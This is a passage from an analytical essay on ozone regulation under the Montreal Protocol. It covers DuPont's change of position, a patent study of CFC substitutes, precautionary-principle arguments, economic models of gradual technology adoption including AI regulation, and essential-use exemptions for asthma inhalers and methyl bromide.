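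DuPont fought the warning once it came. A senior executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". At the same time, according to Dugoua, the company was taking CFCs out of its own sprays to protect its image. DuPont and ICI, the largest British producer, were among the companies that gave up their research on substitutes around 1981.

In 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. It still denied that CFCs were an imminent hazard and described the freeze as a precaution. It also warned that an agreement had to include as many countries as possible, or production would move to countries that had not joined. A freeze was much weaker than the 50 per cent cut that governments agreed on a year later. In 1988, after the treaty, DuPont first proposed to end its remaining CFC production, with a target date of 2000. That year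 it also patented a process for making two of the substitutes, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b.

Nobody has settled why DuPont changed its mind. Litfin argues, and Gareau agrees, that the company came to expect regulation and preferred to shape it. Sunstein calls the reasons unclear and suggests a mixture of public relations and commercial advantage. Any of these explanations is believable, because Dugoua reports that CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1986 and occupied 0.9 per cent of its employees. DuPont could afford to lose the business, unlike a carmaker facing limits on cars. None of these explanations requires a finished substitute, and in Litfin's the expectation of a limit comes first.

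The candidate substitutes were already known. Factories were making HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one, though HCFC-142b behaved too differently from CFCs to be used in existing refrigerators. HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-123 looked most promising because their vapour pressures were close to those of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, so they might work with little change to equipment. But companies had no commercial experience with any of these three.

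In 1987 the EPA assembled a team of experts from five countries, which estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Stephen Andersen had joined the EPA to make the case that industry could replace CFCs. By his own account, he recruited respected experts from companies that were already looking for solutions, so that they could outmanoeuvre the opponents of regulation. Such a team would be likely to lean towards optimism, but even it did not find a cheap replacement chemical. It did find that containing and recycling CFCs would cost less than the new chemicals, and that companies could start doing so sooner.

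### Counting patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua tested these accounts in a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which tracked 14 HCFCs and HFCs that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua searched American patents and a large collection of scientific articles for every English name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has about 40) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

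The counts are low and nearly flat until 1987, and then they climb. But companies might have patented more of everything in those years, so Dugoua compared the counts with those for chemicals that the treaty did not affect. These were hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but do not deplete the ozone layer. The comparison stops at 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles because American law began to regulate emissions of these pollutants in the 1990s.

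The first method, difference-in-differences, takes the rise in patents on the substitutes after 1987 and subtracts the rise in patents on the comparison chemicals over the same years. The difference is the estimated effect. For the comparison to be fair, the two groups should have followed parallel trends beforehand, so Dugoua picked the 28 pollutants whose earlier trend was closest to that of the substitutes. The calculation also allows for differences in subject matter, which an algorithm measured from the words in the documents. The result was 21 extra patents a year for each molecule, compared with an average of 5.4 before the treaty, and 13 extra articles, compared with about 2.

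These figures are inflated, however, because they count a patent once for each of the molecules it names. Of the 3,270 patents, 1,234 name several of the molecules, which brings the total to 5,999 observations.

The second method, synthetic control, avoids this by treating the 14 molecules as one, so that each patent counts once. Dugoua took 30 pollutants with similar counts and used a program to weight them so that their weighted average matched the substitutes' record up to 1985. That average then estimates what would have happened to the substitutes without the treaty. After 1987, the substitutes had 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year than the estimate.

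| Method | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after 1987, with no comparison group | 551% | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | Almost 400% | 576% |
| Synthetic control | About 135% | About 177% |

The last row is the safest to quote, and it still means that patents more than doubled. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Dugoua ran the same procedure on each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it, and most of the resulting gaps were smaller. The size of the increase is also plausible. An earlier forecast was that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. If that forecast was right, patents rose by 0.14 to 0.27 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price, similar to what other researchers have found for energy prices and energy-saving inventions.

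### Were the inventions hidden?

European governments had suspected that American companies already had the substitutes and were keeping quiet about them. If so, the rise in patents would mark the time when the companies disclosed their work, not when they did it.

Dugoua reasons that companies with finished inventions would have rushed to file patents in the autumn of 1987, once the treaty was signed. Several were working on the same molecules, and any that delayed risked losing the patent to a competitor. A rush would have produced a spike in the monthly patent counts, but they climbed gradually, with the clear increase starting in 1989. Patents on HFC-134a, for example, rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

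Of the 566 companies that patented something on these molecules after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before. The established companies still filed 57 per cent of the patents, with DuPont and another American producer, Allied, well ahead of the rest. Within weeks of the signing, both filed a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some processes, but most of their patents came after 1989.

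This refutes the idea that the industry had a finished set of substitutes ready. It is less damaging to Gareau's argument, which needs only the head start. A patent count would also miss things a company may know but cannot patent, such as roughly what a plant will cost.

Another objection is that something other than the treaty caused the rise. Customer demand might explain it, but six of the 14 molecules had only industrial uses that shoppers never see, and patents on nearly all of those also rose sharply. Scientific findings are harder to rule out as a cause. In March 1988, six months after the signing, researchers attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, so companies would have expected stricter rules with or without a treaty. Comparison with benzene cannot separate this effect from the treaty's, because news about ozone did not affect benzene. Dugoua also says that the estimate includes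 the effect of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the national laws that implemented them. The estimate is best read as the effect of several years of tightening regulation that began with the treaty.

### How a modest limit can lead to a strict one

The patents contradict Barrett's model only if the costs in the model must stay fixed. Dugoua proposes that these costs fall as countries make cuts, because companies learn how to carry out the cuts.

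In the ten-country example, suppose that in 1987 a first unit of cuts costs each country 0.8 and a second unit costs 2.5. All ten make the first cut. To do so, their companies test new chemicals and redesign equipment, and by 1990 the second unit costs only 0.9. All ten now agree to the second cut, although a treaty requiring it in 1987 would have kept only three members. Someone who studied only the 1990 agreement would correctly report that cooperation cost little, but would miss that this was because of what companies had done since 1987.

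This argument does not make clear what the treaty adds, because at a cost of 0.8 each country would make the first cut without one, and the same learning would follow. Dugoua answers that costs in 1987 were only expected to be low. Companies still had to do the research, and they had little reason to pay for it unless their competitors faced the same limit.

The trade restrictions also help fill the gap, and Barrett himself points out that the Montreal Protocol had them while the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty had no equivalent. A country that loses 0.5 in trade by staying outside will join even when the first cut costs 1.4, a cut it would never have made alone. The history gives this some support, since no country had made expensive cuts on its own before 1987, whatever analysts concluded about its interests.

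The sceptics are right about the later agreements. When governments decided in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, the largest producers were already starting to close CFC plants. It is hard to imagine the same vote in 1987, when industry lobbied against a full ban and negotiators failed to agree on one. A modest limit came first, then a burst of research, then a strict limit. Pielke describes the later part of this sequence and Benedick describes the earlier part.

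### Which substitutes had to exist first

The sceptical claim can mean that a limit needs a cheap substitute, a proven one, or merely one that somebody can name. These versions fit the ozone record very differently, depending on what people used the chemicals for.

Proven, cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were not enough to end their use, which continued in much of the world. European manufacturers denied that alternatives were available at a time when the European sprays on sale in the United States contained no CFCs. Cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of world CFC use in 1987, weighted by the damage to ozone. According to McDonald (1989), *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US energy department, reported output of the two main CFCs fell from a peak of 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982,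 but was back at 806,476 by 1987.

The first limit was easy for other countries to accept. McDonald points out that they could meet the early cuts just by restricting sprays, while the United States had already used that option in 1978. The sceptics are therefore largely right about the 1987 targets in Europe. This is awkward for Sunstein's argument, because the United States, whose industry supposedly gained most from the treaty, also had to make the harder cuts.

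In refrigeration and air conditioning, by contrast, the limit came while the known substitutes were still unproven and expensive. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was selling it, carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt it as soon as they could get it. Andersen and colleagues credit that promise with giving chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it. Producers also pooled their money for toxicity tests to avoid repeating each other's work. These cases challenge the view that a limit has to wait for a proven or affordable substitute, but not the weaker view that it has to wait only for a known candidate.

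For solvents, even a list of known candidates would have been incomplete. Electronics companies jointly developed the no-wash soldering method, inspired partly by Brazilian engineers at a Ford plant in São Paulo who had made a soldering flux from local plants. After heating, this flux was less corrosive than the usual pine-based kind. A survey of chemical producers in 1987 would have been unlikely to find it.

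Most solutions were of this sort. Dugoua's study counted patents on fluorinated chemicals, which replaced the old chemicals in only about 15 per cent of applications. It therefore covers the hardest part of the problem but leaves out most of the replacements. We cannot credit the treaty with all of the other 85 per cent, which presumably includes the American sprays that had changed a decade before it.

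Halons are the hardest case for the sceptics. No chemical matched them, and the treaty's first committee of halon experts could agree only on a 60 per cent cut. The treaty's members nevertheless ended halon production in industrial countries in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production there. Fire crews stopped releasing halon in tests and training, and electronics experts showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most equipment. Companies could keep copies of their data elsewhere, and users could continue using existing halon. The experts could explain how most users would manage without new supplies, even though nobody had found a new gas.

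The ozone record supports roughly this weaker version of the sceptical view. Governments needed some believable account of how people would cope, but they did not need a substitute that was cheap, proven or chemically similar. Commercial aircraft come closest to an exception, because halon production ended with no accepted replacement for them, and the limit did not produce one. Andersen and colleagues complain that the leftover stocks were so large that airlines saw no need to switch. In 2018 the treaty's halon experts predicted that the industry would ask permission for new production once the stocks ran out.

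## The view that a limit can be right even if no substitute arrives

Supporters of the two views discussed so far judge a limit by whether people find a substitute, so they would count the end of halon production as a failure for commercial aircraft. Someone who holds the precautionary view would judge it by the harm it prevented, and would ask how badly more halon would have damaged the ozone layer, how good the evidence was at the time, and whether anyone could have repaired the damage later. If the evidence was strong enough and the likely damage was severe and lasting enough, they would say that ending production was right even if airlines never find another gas.

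People usually defend this view with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that share the claim that scientific uncertainty does not by itself justify delay in preventing serious harm. The rules have little else in common, and Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) point out in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that scholars often deny that there is a single consistent principle.

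### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. It rules out only that reason, so a government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much. It also doesn't assign the burden of proof.

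The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) goes much further. It came out of a meeting in Wisconsin of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, *The Precautionary Principle*, 1998). Under the statement, any threat of harm to health or the environment creates a duty to take precautions, with no mention of cost. Whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. Decision-makers must also examine every alternative, "including no action", so doing without the activity is an option from the start.

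Philosophers have also discussed a wording meant only for catastrophes, which appears in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

| | Rio | Wingspread | Catastrophe wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe |
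| What follows | Uncertainty cannot excuse delay in taking cost-effective measures | Take precautions | Phase out the activity or restrict it heavily |
| Who must prove what | Not stated | The proponent bears the burden of proof | Not stated, but critics need only show a plausible mechanism |

These differences would have mattered for CFCs in 1974, when Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism but nobody had measured any ozone loss. The Rio wording would have supported restricting CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap. For refrigerators, a government could have argued that replacements costing several times as much were not cost-effective. The case for a limit under the Rio wording therefore still depends partly on substitutes, because they affect what the limit costs. Under the Wingspread wording, DuPont would have had to show that CFCs were harmless, which it could not have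 done.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on regulating AI, quotes the line because critics of such regulation reason in a similar way. A rule that forbids whatever might cause harm until someone proves it safe would forbid the dangerous technology, but it would also forbid the limit and any compromise between the two, because those might cause harm too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the newer and more vivid ones.

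A limit meant to reduce one risk can raise another. Halons threatened the ozone layer, but giving them up could raise the risk of fire. The 1975 scare over sulphuric acid from catalytic converters is an even better example, because a rule meant to protect people from exhaust met a precautionary objection to the converters themselves.

The objection is strong against the Wingspread wording and weak against Rio's, which doesn't forbid anything. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend a version that still requires action. He argues that a precaution must be proportionate. Whoever invokes the principle must decide in advance how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify action. They must then rule out any remedy whose own harms meet that standard. If several remedies remain, they should choose the one with the lowest cost and fewest side effects.

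If the precautionary principle requires a plausible mechanism leading to a catastrophe, halons met that standard as long as severe ozone loss counts as a catastrophe. Extra fires in computer rooms, though bad, did not. The principle then supports a limit on halons without also forbidding one. It would also favour ending the release of halon in fire tests before removing systems that protect people. If any threat of harm is enough, however, the principle forbids both halons and the limit on them. Sunstein is therefore right about versions with a low threshold, and Steel has an answer for those with a high one. But the result still depends mostly on the choice of threshold, and people who already want a limit can look for a threshold that allows it. A high threshold also deals poorly with many moderate harms that add up, such as a large number of fires.

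Another philosopher, Neil Manson, objected that someone can always imagine a limit leading to catastrophe, such as an economic slump that ends in a war. The usual reply is that the danger must be a realistic possibility. Jeroen Hopster finds that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this, despite their other disagreements. Applying this requirement takes scientific judgement, but it separates ozone depletion from Manson's example, because other chemists could test Molina and Rowland's mechanism in a laboratory and nobody had anything comparable for the slump and the war.

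The philosopher Martin Peterson also raised a formal objection, which Stewart (2025) re-examines in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Peterson argued that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely enough to choose between options. Roughly, a rule of always choosing the option less likely to be fatal would require giving up any benefit, however large, for the tiniest reduction in risk. That conflicts with the ordinary assumption that a large enough benefit can make up for a small enough risk. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes two other roles for the principle, as a general constraint on how governments decide and as a demand for strong evidence of safety. Giving it either role is one way to avoid the contradiction, but a constraint of that kind may not settle whether a government should ban halons.

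### When to look only at the worst case

Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes, and Stephen Gardiner worked one out in detail in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner's rule uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd if applied everywhere, as an example from the economist John Harsanyi shows. Someone offered a dull job at home and a much better one in a distant city would have to turn down the better job because the plane might crash.

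Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet conditions he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must be ones that could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires that the outcomes be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller cares a great deal about the better job and has good statistics on air crashes, so the rule does not apply.

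CFC hairspray in 1974 fits the conditions well. Nobody could put a reliable probability on serious ozone loss, and people would have lost little by giving up hairspray, even if no other propellant had existed. Refrigeration fits badly because people care a lot about keeping food and medicine cold. By 1987 the first condition was also less clearly met, because the EPA was estimating how many deaths ozone loss would cause.

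So Gardiner's rule avoids the absurd cases by applying to few cases. It clearly applies mainly where people would lose little by going without, which is also where sceptics would expect a limit to succeed. Defending a limit on something people value highly requires comparing that value with the risk.

### The value of waiting to find out

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an economic argument for caution that assumes neither pessimism nor a dislike of risk. Fisher restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it until a second period, when the planner will know how much the undeveloped land is worth. Development is permanent.

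Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 20, while the undeveloped land will be worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. The undeveloped land will be worth 15 on average, so a planner who compares only averages will build. But a planner who waits can build if the land is worth 0 and leave it undeveloped if it is worth 30, which yields either 20 or 30, an average of 25. The chance to decide later is therefore worth 5, and building at once makes sense only if it brings in more than 5 during the first period.

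In general, this extra value is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E is the average over what might happen. It can never be negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year while studying a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. In Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

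The argument applies only if the planner will learn something by waiting and will still be free to act on it. If a chemical's effects will be no clearer in ten years, the argument gives no reason to wait. The OECD adds that the cost of a policy can also be irreversible, for instance when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Ford's spending on the 1975 exhaust limits carried this risk. A limit therefore does not necessarily keep more choices open than having no limit.

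For CFCs the comparison still favoured caution. The molecules stay in the atmosphere for decades, whereas a government could have lifted a mistaken restriction and let factories start up again at some expense. But the comparison has to be made each time. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Calling a harm irreversible therefore does not show that it is large or that nothing can make up for it.

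### A limit in numbers

The hope of a substitute is another reason to wait, but a ban can be right without it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Using a new technology is worth 100 in total, but it may cause a disaster that does 2,000 worth of harm. If the chance of disaster is p, using it now is worth 100 − 2,000p. A permanent ban is worth 0, so it is better than use once p exceeds 5 per cent. At 6 per cent, use is worth −20, and a ban is right even if everyone knows that nothing will ever replace the technology.

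Now suppose the government bans it for ten years, with a 50 per cent chance that engineers develop a safe version in that time. The safe version would be worth 74 in today's terms, which is roughly what 100 is worth if it comes ten years late and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If no safe version appears, the ban stays. Waiting is then worth half of 74, or 37. It beats immediate use when

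100 − 2,000p < 37

which means when p is above 3.15 per cent. The table gives the same threshold for other chances of success.

| Chance of a safe version in ten years | Value of waiting | Waiting beats immediate use if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 25% | 18.5 | 4.08% |
| 50% | 37 | 3.15% |
| 75% | 55.5 | 2.23% |
| 100% | 74 | 1.3% |

Better prospects for a substitute lower the risk needed to justify a limit, but they do not justify one by themselves. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, using the technology is worth 80, which is more than waiting is worth even if a safe version is certain to arrive. Anyone who argues for a limit only because research is promising, or against one only because there is no substitute, has left out the danger.

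The example can also account for Sunstein's objection. If the ban itself carries a 1 per cent chance of an equally bad disaster, its value falls by 20 and every threshold in the table rises by one percentage point. The ban is then harder to justify, but it is still possible to decide whether to impose it.

When p lies between 3.15 and 5 per cent, the government would do better to lift the ban than to keep it if ten years of research fail to produce a safe version. At 4 per cent, for example, use is worth 20, and planning from the start to lift the ban after failed research would make waiting worth about 44 instead of 37. But companies would then know that they could eventually sell the unsafe version, and they might not search as hard for a safe one. If this reduced the chance of success from 50 per cent to below 37.5 per cent, a strict ban, which stays even if the research fails, would be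 the better policy. Companies would have to believe that the ban would stay, as with the exhaust limits.

Nobody knows the chance of a new kind of disaster precisely. Experts might say only that it lies between 1 and 6 per cent, a range that includes every threshold in the table. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards caution in this situation. One is that people without precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, which here means using 6 per cent and accepting even a permanent ban. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A person could accept either reason without the other. Someone who accepts neither would probably use a figure near the middle of the range, about 3.5 per cent, and would support the ten-year limit only if the chance of a safe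 version was high enough.

### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Governments can also allow a technology for some uses and not others. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, with generative AI in mind. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They assume that a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it, so they make the damage proportional to how productive the new technology has become.

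Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if it gets stuck

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss covers the lasting damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and others follow as μ falls.

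In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to give it up, with yearly damage of between one and five times their output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60.

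Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage grows along with productivity and a sector that cannot stop using the technology suffers it for ever. In the most dangerous sector, yearly damage is five times output, a net loss of four times output. With future values discounted at 4 per cent a year and growth of 2.6 per cent, the total loss is 4 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 286 times current output. With growth of 3.8 per cent, it is 4 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 2,000 times. Growth so close to the discount rate gives the distant future enormous weight, so the 60 years depend heavily on the rates chosen. Part of the delay is also unrelated to danger, because the two technologies start out equally good and there is little to gain at first from switching. When damage is small compared with output, the effect reverses and faster growth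 speeds up adoption, although it should still be gradual.

In the model, private companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the other sectors choose freely. This is a binding limit with no new substitute expected, since the restricted sectors keep using the old technology. The limit ends because people have learned that the danger is smaller than they feared.

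But the model assumes that they learn this as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where harms come to light only through use, so waiting teaches people nothing. Suppose that in each of two periods the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, causes damage of 4. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should use the technology only when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If full use for one period reveals the truth and they can then stop, the technology is worth trying when the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent.

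If they cannot stop, the case for caution regains some of its strength, although Gans finds that a partial trial can still be worthwhile. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and hard to undo once it has spread. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way round it for AI systems. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This works only if the trial can reveal the harm without causing it on a large scale. Testing a few CFC refrigerators in a laboratory, for example, would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

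Most real technologies probably involve both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine them in a model where a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. The best policy in their model is a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had chosen the pace directly with the information it had. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later, which avoids the problem with the ten-year ban at 4 per cent.

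Koh and Sanguanmoo then consider the possibility that people learn to prevent the harm while they wait, which may make a dangerous technology safe. The same kind of cap is still the best policy. They assume that harm is at least as hard to prevent once the technology is widely used as it was before, so moving slowly in the early years can improve the chance of ever making it safe.

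## Exemptions for uses that have no substitute yet

A limit on a whole technology treats all its uses alike, although people would hardly miss some and could die without others. When industrial countries' ban on making CFCs took effect in 1996, hundreds of millions of people with asthma and similar lung diseases were using inhalers with a CFC propellant. According to UNEP (2016), there were no CFC-free inhalers to replace them. Governments kept to the date and exempted the inhalers rather than postponing the ban until substitutes existed.

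If a ban has to wait until the hardest use has a substitute, every refrigerator factory can go on buying CFCs in the meantime. Exemptions let the ban take effect sooner, with production allowed only when an applicant is granted a stated quantity for a stated year. They also avoid part of the problem that Judge Leventhal saw in the car exhaust law, where the only relief was a one-year delay for every manufacturer at once. An electronics firm that had paid to give up CFC solvents lost nothing when inhaler companies got more time.

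### The essential-use test

The treaty's members wrote the test in Copenhagen in 1992, where they also moved the end of CFC production forward to 1996. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, a use must meet two conditions to count as essential.

An exempted use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, so hairspray would not qualify. The decision counts cultural and intellectual matters as part of society's functioning, so an archive could have argued for halon to protect its manuscripts. Profits and jobs are not among the criteria.

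The use must also have no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. Keeping food cold is necessary for health, but new refrigerators could run on other fluids by 1996, so refrigeration would have failed this condition. The decision does not specify how much more an alternative may cost and still count as economically feasible.

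A use that meets both conditions is essential, but that alone does not permit anyone to make more of the chemical. Users must first have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions. Existing stocks and recycled material must also be too small or too impure to meet the need, taking into account that developing countries may need those stocks too. Airlines, for example, have not needed an exemption for halon because they can still draw on old stocks.

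A final clause protects developing countries, which had later deadlines. Production for essential uses is in addition to what producers may make for those countries' basic needs, so an inhaler company in Europe could not use up the developing countries' share. Developing countries could ask for essential-use exemptions only once their own deadlines arrived, in 2010 for CFCs.

### From nomination to decision

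Companies apply to their own government for an exemption. In the United States, according to EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, the agency invited applications more than a year before it issued any allowances. The government then nominated the use to the treaty's secretariat at least nine months before the members' annual meeting, or six months for halons.

TEAP, the treaty's expert panel, had to report at least three months before the meeting, with help from a committee of specialists. Besides recommending whether to accept the request, it had to advise on the quantity, how long the need would last, whether existing stocks could meet it, and how to make alternatives available as soon as possible. It also had to consider which uses that had qualified in earlier years should no longer qualify. All the members discussed the advice in a working group, then decided at their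 meeting. The EPA could then divide the approved amount among American companies but could not exceed it.

The panel did not recommend every request. For 2006, the United States asked for 1,900 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers and the European Community asked for 550. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2004) recommended both, but the panel was "unable to recommend" Russia's request for 286 tonnes or Poland's for 4.2. The panel also noted that countries reported their total stocks but not which companies held them, so one company might ask for new CFCs while another had more than it needed.

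### Asthma inhalers, 1996 to 2015

Members approved the first inhaler exemptions in October 1994, for 1996 and 1997. UNEP's *Decision VI/9* made the quantities subject to annual review. Governments were also to educate doctors and patients about other treatments, and to make good-faith efforts to capture or eliminate the gas that escaped when factories filled and tested the cans.

The national exemptions listed in UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* add up to about 13,000 tonnes for 1996, including 3,457 for the United States and 3,188 for Britain. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs that producers reported making in 1987.

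A substitute existed by then, but only for some patients. UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010) dates the first inhaler with an HFC propellant to 1994, in Britain. It contained salbutamol, the common drug for relieving an asthma attack. Patients who needed a different drug could not use it, nor could patients in countries where regulators had not approved it. Companies had to reformulate their medicines one at a time. Dry powder inhalers need no propellant, but no single type of inhaler suits every patient.

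The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put world use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for 500 million inhalers, and reported that the alternatives were becoming available throughout the European Community. UNEP's *Annex I* lists 5,996 tonnes that members approved in 2000 for use in 2002, nearly all of it for Europe and the United States.

The American quantities rose between 1996 and 1999 and then fell, fastest after 2005. The 1999 figure is from UNEP's *Annex VI*. The later figures come from EPA's annual rules, starting here with *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) and followed by the rules for 2006 and 2007.

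| Year | CFCs for American inhalers (tonnes) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3,457 | Approved by the treaty's members |
| 1999 | 3,906 | Approved by the treaty's members |
| 2002 | 2,900 | Approved by the treaty's members |
| 2005 | 1,820 | Allocated by the EPA |
| 2006 | 1,002 | Allocated by the EPA |
| 2007 | 167 | Allocated by the EPA |

The early exemptions were too generous. In 1999, their peak year, American companies used 2,645 tonnes but had permission to use nearly 50% more. At the end of 2005 the country still held almost 3,000 tonnes, some of it from before the ban. Allocations therefore fell in later years partly because companies were using up their stocks.

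Regulators also began to treat the drugs separately. UNEP records that members decided in 2003 that, after their 2005 meeting, industrial countries would get no more CFCs unless they had submitted a plan for ending the use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol. The United States stopped treating those inhalers as essential at the end of 2008. In April 2010 its drug regulator set separate end dates for most of the remaining medicines, the last in December 2013. American patients bore some of the cost because the new salbutamol inhalers were patented and the CFC versions had been cheap generics.

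Cost was a bigger obstacle in poorer countries. The medical committee reported that CFC-free inhalers from multinational companies were effective but could cost more than local CFC ones, so poor patients could not afford them. This changed as manufacturers in developing countries brought out their own HFC versions. China's exempted CFC use was still growing by 15 to 30 per cent a year around 2010, so an exemption does not by itself reduce a use.

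Russia was late because the international programme that paid for its switch away from CFCs had left out inhalers, and the country's two manufacturers lacked the money to convert their factories. Russia asked for 212 tonnes for 2014, and UNEP records that the committee at first recommended half of that. In the UNEP decision for that year, members noted the delay "with concern" and welcomed Russia's intention not to ask again. For 2015, UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2* exempted 182.61 tonnes for China and nothing for any other country. There were no exemptions after that, and UNEP expected the last CFC inhalers to disappear in 2016. The number of people on inhaled treatment had doubled in the meantime.

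### Methyl bromide and "market disruption"

Growers inject methyl bromide gas into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other valuable crops, to kill worms, fungi and weeds in one treatment. Some of the gas escapes, and its bromine destroys ozone. Industrial countries agreed to reduce production and imports to 75 per cent of the 1991 level in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 30 per cent in 2003, and to stop in 2005. The limits never applied to fumigation for quarantine or before shipment.

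In 1997 the treaty's members wrote a separate test for growers who would still need methyl bromide after 2005. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" if the user has no feasible alternative and going without the gas "would result in a significant market disruption", though the decision does not define "significant".

Under the 1992 test, a strawberry grower would have had to argue that strawberries were necessary for health or critical to society, whereas the 1997 test only required the grower to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the strawberry market. The nominating government decides whether the disruption would be significant. TEAP reviews the other conditions but has no mandate to review that one.

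The condition about alternatives became looser too. An alternative must now be available "to the user" and suit "the crops and circumstances of the nomination". A method that works in Spain may therefore not count against a request from California. This is reasonable because soils and pests differ, but it gives applicants many more grounds for rejecting an alternative.

The new test was stricter in one respect. Unlike the inhaler test, it required industrial countries to show that they had research programmes to develop alternatives and bring them into use, and that someone was making an appropriate effort to get the alternatives approved. The rules on reducing emissions and using existing stocks first stayed much the same.

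### What the United States asked for

The American baseline for methyl bromide, from 1991, was about 25,500 tonnes. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked for an exemption to use 39 per cent of that amount, more than the 30 per cent it had been allowed to make or import in each of the previous two years.

Members could not agree on the requests at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, so they had to call a special meeting in March 2004. There they allowed the United States 35 per cent for 2005, of which no more than 30 per cent could be new production. They added about 2 per cent later in 2004. In its first year, the ban therefore barely changed how much new production was available to American growers.

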